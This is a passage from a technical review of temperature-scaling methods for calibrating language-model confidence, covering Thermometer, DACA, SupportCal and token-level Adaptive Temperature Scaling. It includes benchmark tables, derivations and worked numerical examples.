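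| Model | Benchmark | ECE, pooled temperature | ECE, Thermometer | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | MMLU | 0.119 | 0.078 | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | BIG-bench | 0.087 | 0.090 | none |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | MRQA | 0.071 | 0.065 | 14% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | MMLU | 0.093 | 0.080 | 43% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | BIG-bench | 0.121 | 0.078 | 55% |

Thermometer's clearest success was on MMLU with LLaMA, where it lowered the ECE on all 57 subjects compared with no scaling. Its predicted temperatures also correlated with those fitted on each subject's own labels.

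On BIG-bench, LLaMA did no better with predicted temperatures than with a pooled one. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tasks, which range from unit conversion to recognising digits drawn in text characters. That can't be the full explanation, since Thermometer beat the pooled temperature on 20 of the same 23 tasks with FLAN-T5-XL. Part of the difference is that the pooled temperature was already fairly good for LLaMA but poor for FLAN, which left more room for improvement with FLAN. On MRQA, Thermometer did better on four of six datasets, which is weak evidence because there are so few.

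Other methods without labels mostly did worse than Thermometer. On MMLU, asking LLaMA to state its confidence in words gave an ECE of 0.315, higher than the unscaled model's 0.260. CAPE, which averages the model's probabilities over different orderings of the options, gave 0.196. On MRQA, CAPE reached 0.067, almost level with Thermometer, but it has to run the model several times for each question.

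Thermometer adds only about 0.5% to the model's running time. Training also takes little compute, because the language model can run once on each training question and store the vectors. The main burden is the labelled data. For BIG-bench, Shen and colleagues kept only tasks with at least 1,000 training questions, so each predictor learned from 22 such tasks.

### How much data the predictor needs

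On MMLU, Thermometer had a lower average ECE than a temperature fitted to the task's own labels only when there were fewer than about 30 labelled questions. Fitting probably needs even fewer labels to match Thermometer on BIG-bench with LLaMA, where the predicted temperature is further from the best one, but the Thermometer paper reports this comparison only for MMLU.

This narrows the case for Thermometer. Someone with one important task can usually label 30 questions in an afternoon. Thermometer is more useful to someone who runs a model on many tasks, or whose users bring new ones every day.

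Training the predictor also takes a good number of labelled tasks. Shen and colleagues trained predictors on 5, 10, 25 and 56 subjects. Calibration improved sharply between 5 and 10 subjects and then more slowly, with no sign of levelling off by 56. With a handful of labelled tasks, a pooled temperature is the safer choice, and the test on held-out tasks from the previous section can compare the two directly.

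The predictor has to be nonlinear, but its exact design hardly matters. A linear predictor had an ECE of 0.102 on MMLU, closer to the pooled temperature's ECE than to the standard network's. Three nonlinear designs, including the standard one, had ECEs within 0.004 of each other.

The number of unlabelled prompts matters even less:

| Prompts used to predict the temperature | ECE on MMLU |
|---|---|
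| 1 | 0.081 |
| 16 | 0.074 |
| 128 | 0.078 |

These differences are well within the margin of error. A mathematical bound in the paper partly explains this, since the error from using a sample of prompts shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. But for a single prompt to work so well, the predictor must give similar outputs across a whole subject. Its outputs seem to depend more on the kind of question than on how difficult each one is.

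Shen and colleagues also tried predicting a separate temperature for each question, as Joy and colleagues did for images. This improved on the unscaled model, but averaging the predicted temperatures over the task did slightly but consistently better. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions. The comparison used an adapted version of Thermometer, not a method designed for single questions, so it doesn't rule out a better per-question predictor.

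### What "universal" covers

The full title of the Thermometer paper includes the phrase "towards universal calibration", but the paper claims this only for tasks similar to those in training. The evidence extends somewhat beyond new subjects in the same exam. Predictors trained on BIG-bench improved calibration on MMLU, and vice versa, although the two benchmarks differ in the number of options and the kinds of question.

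Predicted temperatures also carried over to larger models in the same family. Shen and colleagues ran the prompts through LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, then applied the predicted temperatures to the logits of the 13B and 70B versions. This improved calibration on most subjects compared with no scaling. Temperatures predicted using the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XL also worked for related models with 11 and 20 billion parameters. The approach could help people who have access to a large model's log-probabilities but not its hidden states, as long as a smaller open model from the same family exists.

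Without such a relative, Thermometer needs the last-layer vectors, which rules out most models that are available only through a company's interface. Every result above also comes from prompts that list lettered options and end with "Answer:". Jin and colleagues' move from chat data to multiple choice shows that a temperature can fail badly when the format changes. Thermometer might do better because its prediction depends on the new prompts, but that prediction would still be based on examples in another format. A bad temperature would look plausible, so nobody would notice it without labels, and thirty labels would be too few for a reliable check.

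Both language model families in these tests are also old by now. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Thermometer on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and on a newer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They were studying self-improvement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers over several rounds. Repeated revision made the models more overconfident on MMLU, so the researchers tried calibrating before the revisions, after them and between rounds.

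The paper's abstract favours calibrating at every round, but its introduction says that revising first and calibrating at the end gave the lowest ECE. The paper is better evidence that researchers have found Thermometer practical to use on a reasoning model than that the predicted temperatures fit such a model well.

### Using the base model in place of labels

DACA starts from the observation that base models are usually better calibrated than their tuned versions. If so, the base model's probabilities can stand in for the missing answer key. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, run both models on the same unlabelled questions and look for the temperature that brings the tuned model closest to the base model:

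$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z(x)/T)\bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the tuned model's logits for the options of question $x$. Up to a constant, the KL divergence is the usual NLL, except that the weight is spread over the options in proportion to the base model's probabilities instead of all going to the correct option. The search is as easy as before, and the base model is no longer needed once the temperature is known.

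Applying this rule to every question makes the tuned model underconfident because the two models choose different options on some questions. On those questions, the base model's confidence refers to its own answer and is a poor guide to whether the tuned model is right. Preference tuning and the other later stages of training together usually raise accuracy, so the tuned model tends to be right more often than the base model's confidence would suggest.

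If the base model gives the tuned model's top choice a lower probability than a random guess would, raising the temperature may keep improving the match indefinitely. Luo and colleagues state this as a general rule, but it is exact only for two options. Suppose the tuned model's logits for four options are 5, 4, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05. The base model gives the tuned model's top choice less than the 0.25 of a random guess, yet the best temperature is finite because the base model gives 0.70 to the second choice, whose logit is close to the first's.

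Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group, prove in *SupportCal* that a finite temperature exists exactly when the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is higher than their plain average. For many questions, the condition compares the totals of these two averages. The condition for fitting on labels is the same, but with the correct answers in place of the base model's probabilities.

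DACA's solution is to leave out every question on which the models disagree and fit the temperature on the rest.

### Results for DACA

The next table gives ECEs from Luo and colleagues. MedMCQA contains medical entrance-exam questions, and MathQA contains math word problems. All the models are instruction- or preference-tuned.

| Model | Benchmark | No scaling | DACA | Temperature fitted on labels |
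|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

On MMLU, the method without labels beat the one with them, probably because both had only each subject's small validation set to work with. A label identifies only the correct option, while the base model's probabilities estimate how likely each option is, so a few dozen questions without labels can determine the temperature better than the same number with them. The comparison is fairer on MedMCQA, where the fit used 30% of a large dataset and the two methods performed equally well.

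In the last row, where the base model is a poor guide, DACA left the specialised mathematics model with two and a half times the error of a labelled fit on MathQA. For Qwen2.5-14B on the same benchmark, DACA gave a lower ECE than fitting with labels (0.028 against 0.052) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213), so DACA's advantage there is doubtful.

The method also works with a base model other than the tuned model's own. For GPT-4o, whose base version is not public, Luo and colleagues used three small open base models in turn. On MedMCQA, the ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated base model gave the lowest ECE. DeepSeek-V3 improved by a similar amount. The method requires the large model's log-probabilities for the answer options, but not its hidden states.

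They also followed Llama-3.1-8B through successive stages of training, again on MedMCQA:

| Training so far | No scaling | DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| + DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| + RL on problems with checkable answers | 0.252 | 0.060 |

Most of the added overconfidence came with DPO, and the RL stage hardly changed it. This is somewhat reassuring about RL with checkable rewards, whose effects may differ from pure sharpening. However, the result comes from a single model that picks a letter without writing out any reasoning, and its RL stage may have been light compared with that of a dedicated reasoning model.

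Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran DACA independently on MMLU in *BaseCal*. DACA reduced ECE from 0.107 to 0.047 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.257 to 0.070 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.247 to 0.056 for Olmo2-7B, so the improvement doesn't depend on one group's code or choice of models.

### Whether to drop the disagreements

The tuned model must still answer questions that the fit leaves out because the base model disagrees, and it is likely to be wrong more often on those. A temperature fitted only on questions where the models agree can therefore be too low.

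An invented example shows both errors. A tuned model answers 100 questions with four options each, and on each question its logits are 6 for its choice and 0 for the other three. On 70 questions, the base model makes the same choice with a confidence of 0.80, and 80% of these answers are right. On the other 30, the base model picks a different option and gives the tuned model's choice a probability of only 0.25, but half of the tuned model's answers are right. The tuned model's overall accuracy is 71%.

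| Questions used in the fit | T | Tuned model's confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements only | 2.41 | 0.800 | +0.090 |
| Agreements, and disagreements at half weight | 3.06 | 0.703 | −0.007 |
| All, at full weight | 3.63 | 0.635 | −0.075 |

Luo, Lin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they put disagreements back into the fit a few at a time, the average ECE fell until they had restored about 40% to 60% of them, then rose again. The choice affects a lot of data, because the typical model in their pool disagreed with its base version on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions.

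The method, SupportCal, keeps the agreements at full weight and gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. To compute this weight, it first divides the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice by the base model's probability for its own choice, which gives 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, in the example. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models of similar size. A disagreement gets the most weight when several base models give the tuned model's choice nearly as much probability as their own.

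Compared with DACA, this lowered the average ECE from 0.067 to 0.051 over 12 models on MedMCQA, and from 0.078 to 0.057 over seven models on MathQA. Gemma3-4B alone accounted for a third of the total improvement on MedMCQA, with its ECE falling from 0.092 to 0.029, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 0.030 to 0.028. For many models, the simpler rule loses little, so running several extra base models may not be worth the trouble.

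A more direct alternative skips the temperature and reports the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer. In Tan and colleagues' tests on MMLU, this gave ECEs of 0.038, 0.039 and 0.047 for the three models, lower than DACA's each time. The Brier scores were lower too. This suggests that the base model's probabilities are useful even where the models disagree, which supports giving those questions some weight. However, this method runs the base model on every question, whereas DACA runs it only during the fit.

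All of these methods inherit the base model's mistakes. If the base model is overconfident on a task, matching it leaves the tuned model overconfident too, and there are no labels to check against. Many developers also don't release their base models.

Reasoning models may be an even harder case. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested base-model confidence on the answers of five Qwen3 models, both with and without their written reasoning. The base model's confidence did worse on every model and dataset than self-consistency, which asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. The experiment did not fit a temperature to the base model's confidence, but a temperature fitted to a poor target is unlikely to be reliable.

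None of these papers compares Thermometer and DACA directly. Luo and colleagues left Thermometer out because it needs labelled data and a separate network, and the two papers tested different models. The choice between them depends mostly on whether one has the labelled questions from many similar tasks and access to hidden states that Thermometer needs, or the well-calibrated base model that DACA needs.

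## Predicting a temperature for every token

Thermometer and DACA each produce one temperature for a whole task. A preference-tuned model makes a prediction for every token in an answer, and it can be far too confident in some of these predictions and about right in others. Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), by Xie and colleagues, predicts a separate temperature for each token.

### Why one temperature suits running text badly

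In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word answers a question, and the others mostly follow from grammar. Xie and colleagues argue that tokens carrying facts or answers make up a small share of any text, so they have little influence on a temperature fitted to all of it. They add that miscalibration after RLHF varies a good deal with the type of token.

Suppose a model always chooses between two tokens, and its preferred token always has a logit 3 higher than the other, which gives a confidence of 0.953. Its accuracy matches that confidence on filler tokens but is only 70% on answer tokens.

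| | Filler tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 95% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 0.953 | 0.70 |
| Best temperature | 1 | 3.54 |
| Confidence at T = 1.09, the best single temperature | 0.940 | 0.940 |

With a single temperature, the model is still overconfident on the answer tokens by 0.24, barely less than the 0.253 before scaling. Fitting the temperature on the answer tokens alone would solve this, but would require marking them in the training text first. ATS is meant to learn the distinction from the model's hidden states instead. Like Thermometer, it can work only if those states contain some information about where the model tends to be wrong.

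### How ATS works

ATS adds one more transformer layer, of the same design as the language model's own layers. Like Thermometer, this layer reads the last-layer vectors, but it outputs a separate number, $\tau_t$, for each position $t$ in the text. The adjusted probabilities are

$$q_t = \text{softmax}(e^{\tau_t} z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the list of logits at that position. The factor $e^{\tau_t}$ is an inverse temperature, and the exponential keeps it positive. An output of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and an output of −0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 1.65. All the logits at a position share one factor, so the ranking of possible next tokens stays the same.

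The added layer is causal, meaning its output depends only on the current and earlier positions, so the temperature is available before the model picks the next token. In tests on written answers, though, Xie and colleagues sampled each answer from the original model and used ATS only to rescore it.

They trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a collection of instructions with responses written by GPT-4, not on the test benchmarks. Two passes over the data took about six hours on one graphics processor. The extra layer increased the model's running time from 1.04 to 1.12 seconds. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 32 layers, so one more adds roughly 200 million weights, about 30 times as many as Thermometer's predictor has.

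### The selective smoothing loss

During training, the model's top-ranked token at each position either matches the token in the reference response or does not. Xie and colleagues use a different loss in each case:

$$\ell(q, y) = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log q_y & \text{if the top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \log q_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

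Here $y$ is the reference token, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. When the model is right, the loss is the NLL (cross-entropy) multiplied by 1 − α. When the model is wrong, the loss doesn't depend on which token was correct and is lowest when every token in the vocabulary has equal probability.

Using cross-entropy at every position would be simpler, but it can make a model more confident in a wrong token. In an invented example, the wrong token has the highest logit, 10, the right token has 9, and the other 31,998 tokens have 0. The table gives the probabilities at T = 1 and at the temperature that minimises cross-entropy for this prediction.

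| T | Wrong token | Right token | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Lowering the temperature moves probability from the many unlikely tokens to the two most likely ones, mostly to the wrong one. The equal-probability target never has this effect, because its loss only falls as the temperature rises. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is one reason cross-entropy did worse in their tests.

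The loss counts a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the reference response, even if the meaning is the same, as when the model prefers "big" where GPT-4 wrote "large". ATS therefore learns to lower confidence where several wordings would do, as well as where the model may have a fact wrong, although a user who wants to know whether an answer is true cares only about factual errors.

### What the weight α does

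The role of α follows from a short derivation, which is not in Xie and colleagues' paper. Take a group of positions where the model's top token is right with probability $a$, and suppose the added layer could set the whole distribution freely. The expected loss is then

$$-(1-\alpha)\,a\,\log q_{\text{top}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha(1-a)}{|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} \log q_i$$

This is a weighted sum of negative log-probabilities, and such a sum is lowest when each probability is proportional to its weight. The top token has the weight $(1-\alpha)a$ from the first term and $\alpha(1-a)/|V|$ from the second. Dividing by the total gives

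$$q_{\text{top}} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha(1-a)/|V|}{(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha(1-a)}$$

At α = 0.5 this simplifies to $a + (1-a)/|V|$. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the second term is negligible and confidence almost exactly equals accuracy.

Any other α introduces an error. If we ignore the negligible part, the odds on the top token are the right odds multiplied by (1 − α)/α. A weight of 0.1 makes them nine times the right odds, and a weight of 0.6 makes them a third too low. The next table shows the ideal confidence for an accuracy of 0.70 alongside the results that Xie and colleagues got on MMLU with Llama-2-7b-Chat.

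| α | Ideal confidence when accuracy is 0.70 | ECE on MMLU | Brier score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.197 | 0.254 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.172 | 0.243 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.151 | 0.236 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.134 | 0.231 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.227 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.113 | 0.224 |

Calibration on MMLU was best at α = 0.6, where the loss favors underconfidence. This is probably because a layer trained on chat data at α = 0.5 left the model overconfident about option letters, and the extra smoothing offset some of that overconfidence. Xie and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results because 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA, another test benchmark. They didn't train on benchmark labels, but they apparently used them to choose α.

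### Why a temperature responds so strongly to the loss

If each probability could be chosen freely, cross-entropy would set the top token's probability to $a$, as would selective smoothing at α = 0.5. They lead to different temperatures because a temperature can't set each probability separately.

Another invented example shows how much the best temperatures for cross-entropy and selective smoothing can differ. The leading token has a logit of 20, its only rival has 17, and 31,998 others have 0. The leader is right 70% of the time and the rival 30%. At the best temperature, the average logit under the model's probabilities equals the average logit under the target. That average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 17 = 19.1 for cross-entropy, but about 14.0 for selective smoothing, which spreads the 30% over the whole vocabulary, where almost every logit is 0.

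| Fit | T | Confidence over the whole vocabulary | Confidence over the two leading tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.45 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Selective smoothing, α = 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Cross-entropy gives a lower temperature than selective smoothing because raising it further would move probability to thousands of tokens that are never right. Selective smoothing rewards putting some probability on those tokens, and it raises the temperature so far that confidence over the whole vocabulary falls to 0.60, below the accuracy of 0.70. But a multiple-choice test usually excludes those tokens, and over the two leading tokens the model is still overconfident by 0.14. Fitting on those two tokens alone would give T = 3.54 and a confidence of 0.70.

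Changing the loss can therefore lower confidence considerably, even when every token gets the same temperature. The example also helps explain why a single temperature tends to do little to improve calibration on option letters when it is fitted on chat text with cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary.

### Results on three benchmarks

Xie and colleagues tested three chat models on MMLU and on two sets of questions with written answers, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA questions invite common falsehoods. They measured confidence in a written answer as the average probability of its tokens. The single temperature in the table was fitted on the same chat data as ATS.

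| Model | Benchmark | ECE, no scaling | ECE, one temperature | ECE, ATS | Brier, one temperature | Brier, ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.227 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.224 | 0.217 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.463 | 0.264 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
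| Qwen-7b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 | 0.262 | 0.188 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 | 0.418 | 0.267 |

Although ATS was trained on unrelated chat data, it had a lower ECE than the single temperature in all nine cases, and on MMLU and TruthfulQA it cut the error by roughly half or more. Vector scaling, applied to the whole vocabulary, was usually much worse than ATS, and on MMLU it was worse than no scaling.

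ATS looks weakest on TriviaQA. With Qwen, it hardly reduced the error and left the model slightly underconfident. Vector scaling did marginally better (0.252). With the larger Llama model, a single temperature calibrated the model almost as well as ATS and gave a better Brier score.

Even ATS's success with the smaller Llama on TriviaQA is less clear than it looks. The calibration part of the Brier score is at least the squared ECE, which is 0.035 with the single temperature and 0.005 with ATS. If refinement error had stayed the same, the Brier score should have dropped by about 0.03, but it dropped by only 0.007. Unless a few badly miscalibrated answers account for most of ATS's remaining calibration error, ATS made the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

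A single temperature can't do much damage to how questions rank by confidence, but separate temperatures can. Two questions with the same logits can get different confidences, and a question that ranked above another can end up below it, even with only two options. This could help if the layer gives higher temperatures to answers more likely to be wrong. On MMLU, the Brier scores improved roughly as much as the lower ECEs would suggest, so ATS shows no sign of harm there. Xie and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure the effect directly.

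On TruthfulQA, ATS removed a great deal of overconfidence, but for all three models its Brier score was worse than that of a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Llama-2-7b-Chat, for example, answered 32.2% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.322 would have a Brier score of 0.218, while ATS scored 0.264.

The MMLU figures also have limits. Xie and colleagues combined all 57 subjects before computing ECE, which can hide errors that cancel between subjects. Shen and colleagues averaged the subjects' ECEs and defined confidence differently, so their results for the same Llama model allow only a rough comparison with ATS. Still, without any multiple-choice training data, ATS did about as well (ECE 0.125) as their pooled temperature (0.119), though not as well as Thermometer (0.078).

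### Whether the gain comes from adapting by token

Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with cross-entropy and ATS with selective smoothing. The main comparison therefore changes the loss and the number of temperatures at the same time. One of their ablations (tests that change a single component) partly separates these for Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU:

| | Cross-entropy | Selective smoothing |
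|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.270 | not reported |
| ATS | 0.226 | 0.125 |

Adapting the temperature by token lowered ECE by 0.044 with cross-entropy. Changing the loss then lowered it by another 0.101, 70% of the total improvement over a single temperature. Label smoothing, a related loss, mixes a uniform distribution into the target at every position, whether the model is right or wrong. With a mixing weight of 0.3, it brought ECE to 0.149. Most of the benefit therefore came with some form of uniform target, and restricting that target to the model's errors added a smaller improvement.

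Filling the empty cell would show how much the loss helps without adaptation. If a single temperature fitted with selective smoothing reached about 0.13, nearly all of the improvement would come from the loss, and the extra layer would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 0.27, the loss would help only when combined with adaptation. The invented example with 32,000 tokens suggests a result in between, but it doesn't replace the experiment, which would take very little compute.

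The design of the layer mattered much less than the loss:

| Predictor | ECE on MMLU | Brier score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.140 | 0.233 |
| Small neural network | 0.132 | 0.230 |
| Transformer layer | 0.125 | 0.227 |

A linear predictor uses only the vector at the current position, while a transformer layer can also use information from earlier positions, which improved the result by 0.015. The simplest predictor achieved about 90% of the improvement over the single temperature, so it is a reasonable one to try first.

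MMLU is also an odd test of token-level adaptation, because each answer is one letter at the same point in the prompt. ATS could do well there by detecting the answer position and always giving it roughly the same high temperature. That would improve on fitting one temperature to all tokens, since the example with filler tokens needs this adjustment. But a user could get the same effect by fitting one temperature on answer letters.

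Testing whether ATS distinguishes between questions takes little compute. After ATS is run on a benchmark, each temperature it predicted at the answer position is replaced with the average over all questions. If ECE and AUROC barely change, ATS has learned a good overall temperature for that kind of position but does not distinguish between questions. If they get worse, the individual predictions carry useful information. Shen and colleagues ran a version of this test on Thermometer and found that the average did slightly better.

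Xie and colleagues offer some evidence that ATS responds to content. In their examples from TruthfulQA, the adjusted model is much less confident in tokens that contain inaccuracies. But these selected examples don't show how often ATS misses a false statement or lowers confidence in a true one.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* later made a comparison that was fairer to the single temperature, testing both methods with both losses on three newer models. The single temperature mostly gave better confidence estimates for the meaning of short answers.

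Work on ambiguous labels also suggests that the labels used to fit a calibration method can matter more than the method's flexibility. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied image and text classifiers on questions where human annotators disagree. Researchers usually treat the majority label as correct, which hides the disagreement. In an artificial test with three classes, fitting a temperature to majority labels lowered ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels. The same temperature raised ECE from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' full range of views.

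Extra parameters did not help when the calibrator was fitted to the wrong target. When fitted to majority labels, a calibrator with a full matrix of weights matched the annotators consistently less well than a single temperature did. When fitted to the full range of labels, the same kind of calibrator had 55% to 87% less error than ordinary temperature scaling. Tao and colleagues didn't test chat models, and a reference response is closer to one person's label than to a majority vote, so we can infer little about ATS directly from their results. However, ATS's ablation shows the same pattern.

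### What hindsight gains from a temperature per token

The best possible temperature for every token is easy to define in speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large target model checks them all at once. The aim is to match the target model's probabilities, whether or not the text is correct. If the target gives a token probability $p(x)$ and the draft gives it $q(x)$, the chance that the target accepts a proposed token is

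$$\sum_x \min\bigl(p(x), q(x)\bigr)$$

For example, if the target gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the draft gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the chance is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The chance reaches 1 when the two distributions are identical. Changing the draft's temperature affects only the speed, because the checking procedure preserves the target's distribution.

*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that draft models are usually underconfident compared with their targets, so the best draft temperature is below 1. In live tests on three model pairs, using one temperature per pair raised the number of tokens produced per check by 9% to 11%.

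They then asked how much a separate temperature for each token could add. To test many settings with little compute, they saved the two models' hidden states from earlier runs and recomputed the chance of acceptance at each position. With hindsight, they could pick the temperature that best matched the target at each position. They also trained small networks to predict this temperature from the draft model's hidden state, with or without the target's most recent saved state. The table shows the estimated number of tokens per check for each target model and type of draft model, averaged over eight tasks in mathematics, coding and chat.

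| Draft temperature | GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every token | 3.07 | 3.63 | 4.07 |
| One per task, chosen on separate data | 3.51 | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Predicted for each token from the draft's state | 3.51 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Predicted for each token from both models' states | 3.52 | 4.11 | 4.47 |
| Best for each token, with hindsight | 4.06 | 4.76 | 4.92 |

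Choosing each token's temperature in hindsight improved on the single temperature by more than the single temperature had improved on T = 1. The trained predictors achieved at most about 5% of that additional gain. They did slightly better than one temperature per task on the first two pairs and slightly worse on the third.

Simplifying the problem to a choice between two settings, T = 0 (always propose the top token) and T = 1, didn't help. Choosing between them with hindsight kept 70% to 76% of that additional gain, but networks trained to make the choice did worse than one temperature per task on all three pairs. Liu and colleagues tested a correction shared across tokens. They gave each of the seven top-ranked tokens its own temperature, with an eighth for all the rest, and searched about 1.7 million combinations. The results were practically the same as with a single temperature.

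These predictors were much smaller than the layer in ATS. They were linear or had 8 or 32 hidden units, and their input was only one saved state from each model, without the earlier positions. Liu and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each task on 40% of its prompts, which meant 12 prompts for one mathematics competition. A larger predictor with more data might do better, but ATS's ablation offers only modest support for this, since its transformer layer beat a linear predictor by just 0.015.

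The gap between hindsight and prediction is also unsurprising. Hindsight used the target model's probabilities at the same position, while a small network would have to predict what a much larger model will compute there. Hindsight is even less informative for calibration against correct answers. The best temperature is close to zero for a right answer and infinite for a wrong answer with two options, so choosing it in hindsight amounts to knowing which answers are right. A large gain from hindsight therefore shows that one temperature is imperfect for individual tokens, but not that any method can predict better ones.

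### Other adaptive temperatures

Adaptive methods have had better results on image classifiers. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) compares several methods on three image datasets with five networks each. Its new adaptive method had a lower calibration error than a single temperature in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, and an earlier adaptive method, AdaTS, did in 14. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 3.71 without scaling, 2.26 with a single temperature, 2.06 with AdaTS and 1.68 with the new method. This success may not carry over to ATS, because an image classifier makes one prediction per image, which has a definite label, while most tokens in chat data have no such label.

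Computation is rarely the deciding factor. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), fitting a single temperature took 2.42 seconds. The paper's own method, which sets a temperature for each example, added little computation per prediction. By contrast, searching for a separate temperature for each of 1,000 classes took more than an hour.

*CarBoN* (2025) learns a temperature for each input, together with a shift in the model's logits, to steer the model towards high-reward answers. It calls this calibration, but a temperature that makes such answers more likely need not make the model's confidence match its accuracy.

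## Free-form answers and answers reached by reasoning

A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so a temperature acts directly on the model's confidence in it. A free-form answer is a string of tokens, and its probability is split among different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" for the capital of Australia. The model doesn't compute a softmax over the possible answers, so there is no single probability to rescale. A researcher has to construct a confidence measure first, and the effect of a temperature depends on how that measure is constructed.

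### Three kinds of confidence for a written answer

In their tests of ATS, Xie and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This needs no extra runs of the model, but the result depends on the wording. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, and gives 0.98 to each of five filler tokens that come before it in a full sentence. Averaging gives the one-word answer a confidence of 0.50 and the sentence 0.90, although the model is equally unsure of the fact in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives the sentence 0.45, which is the probability of that exact wording, and the product keeps shrinking as answers get longer. A temperature fitted to either the average or the product partly corrects for how wordy the model is.

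Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a refined version of the product of token probabilities on long scientific answers and found that it was still poorly calibrated. This version sorts the most likely alternatives to each token into those that agree with the answer and those that contradict it, so that differences in wording alone affect the score less.

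Another approach asks the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues had the model label its answer true or false, and Shen and colleagues used a yes/no version in their reading-comprehension tests of Thermometer. The confidence is then the probability of one of two tokens, so fitting a temperature works the same way as for a question with two options.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows the effect of temperature scaling on yes/no questions about whether one thing causes another. Raising the temperature lowered ECE and the Brier score for Gemma-31B. Qwen2.5-72B had a lower ECE and changed less. AUROC hardly changed for either model, as expected with two options. The same arithmetic applies to questions about a model's own answers, although these questions were not of that kind.

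If a model labels nearly all its answers correct but only 30% of them are, no temperature can calibrate it, though Platt scaling can because it also adds an offset.

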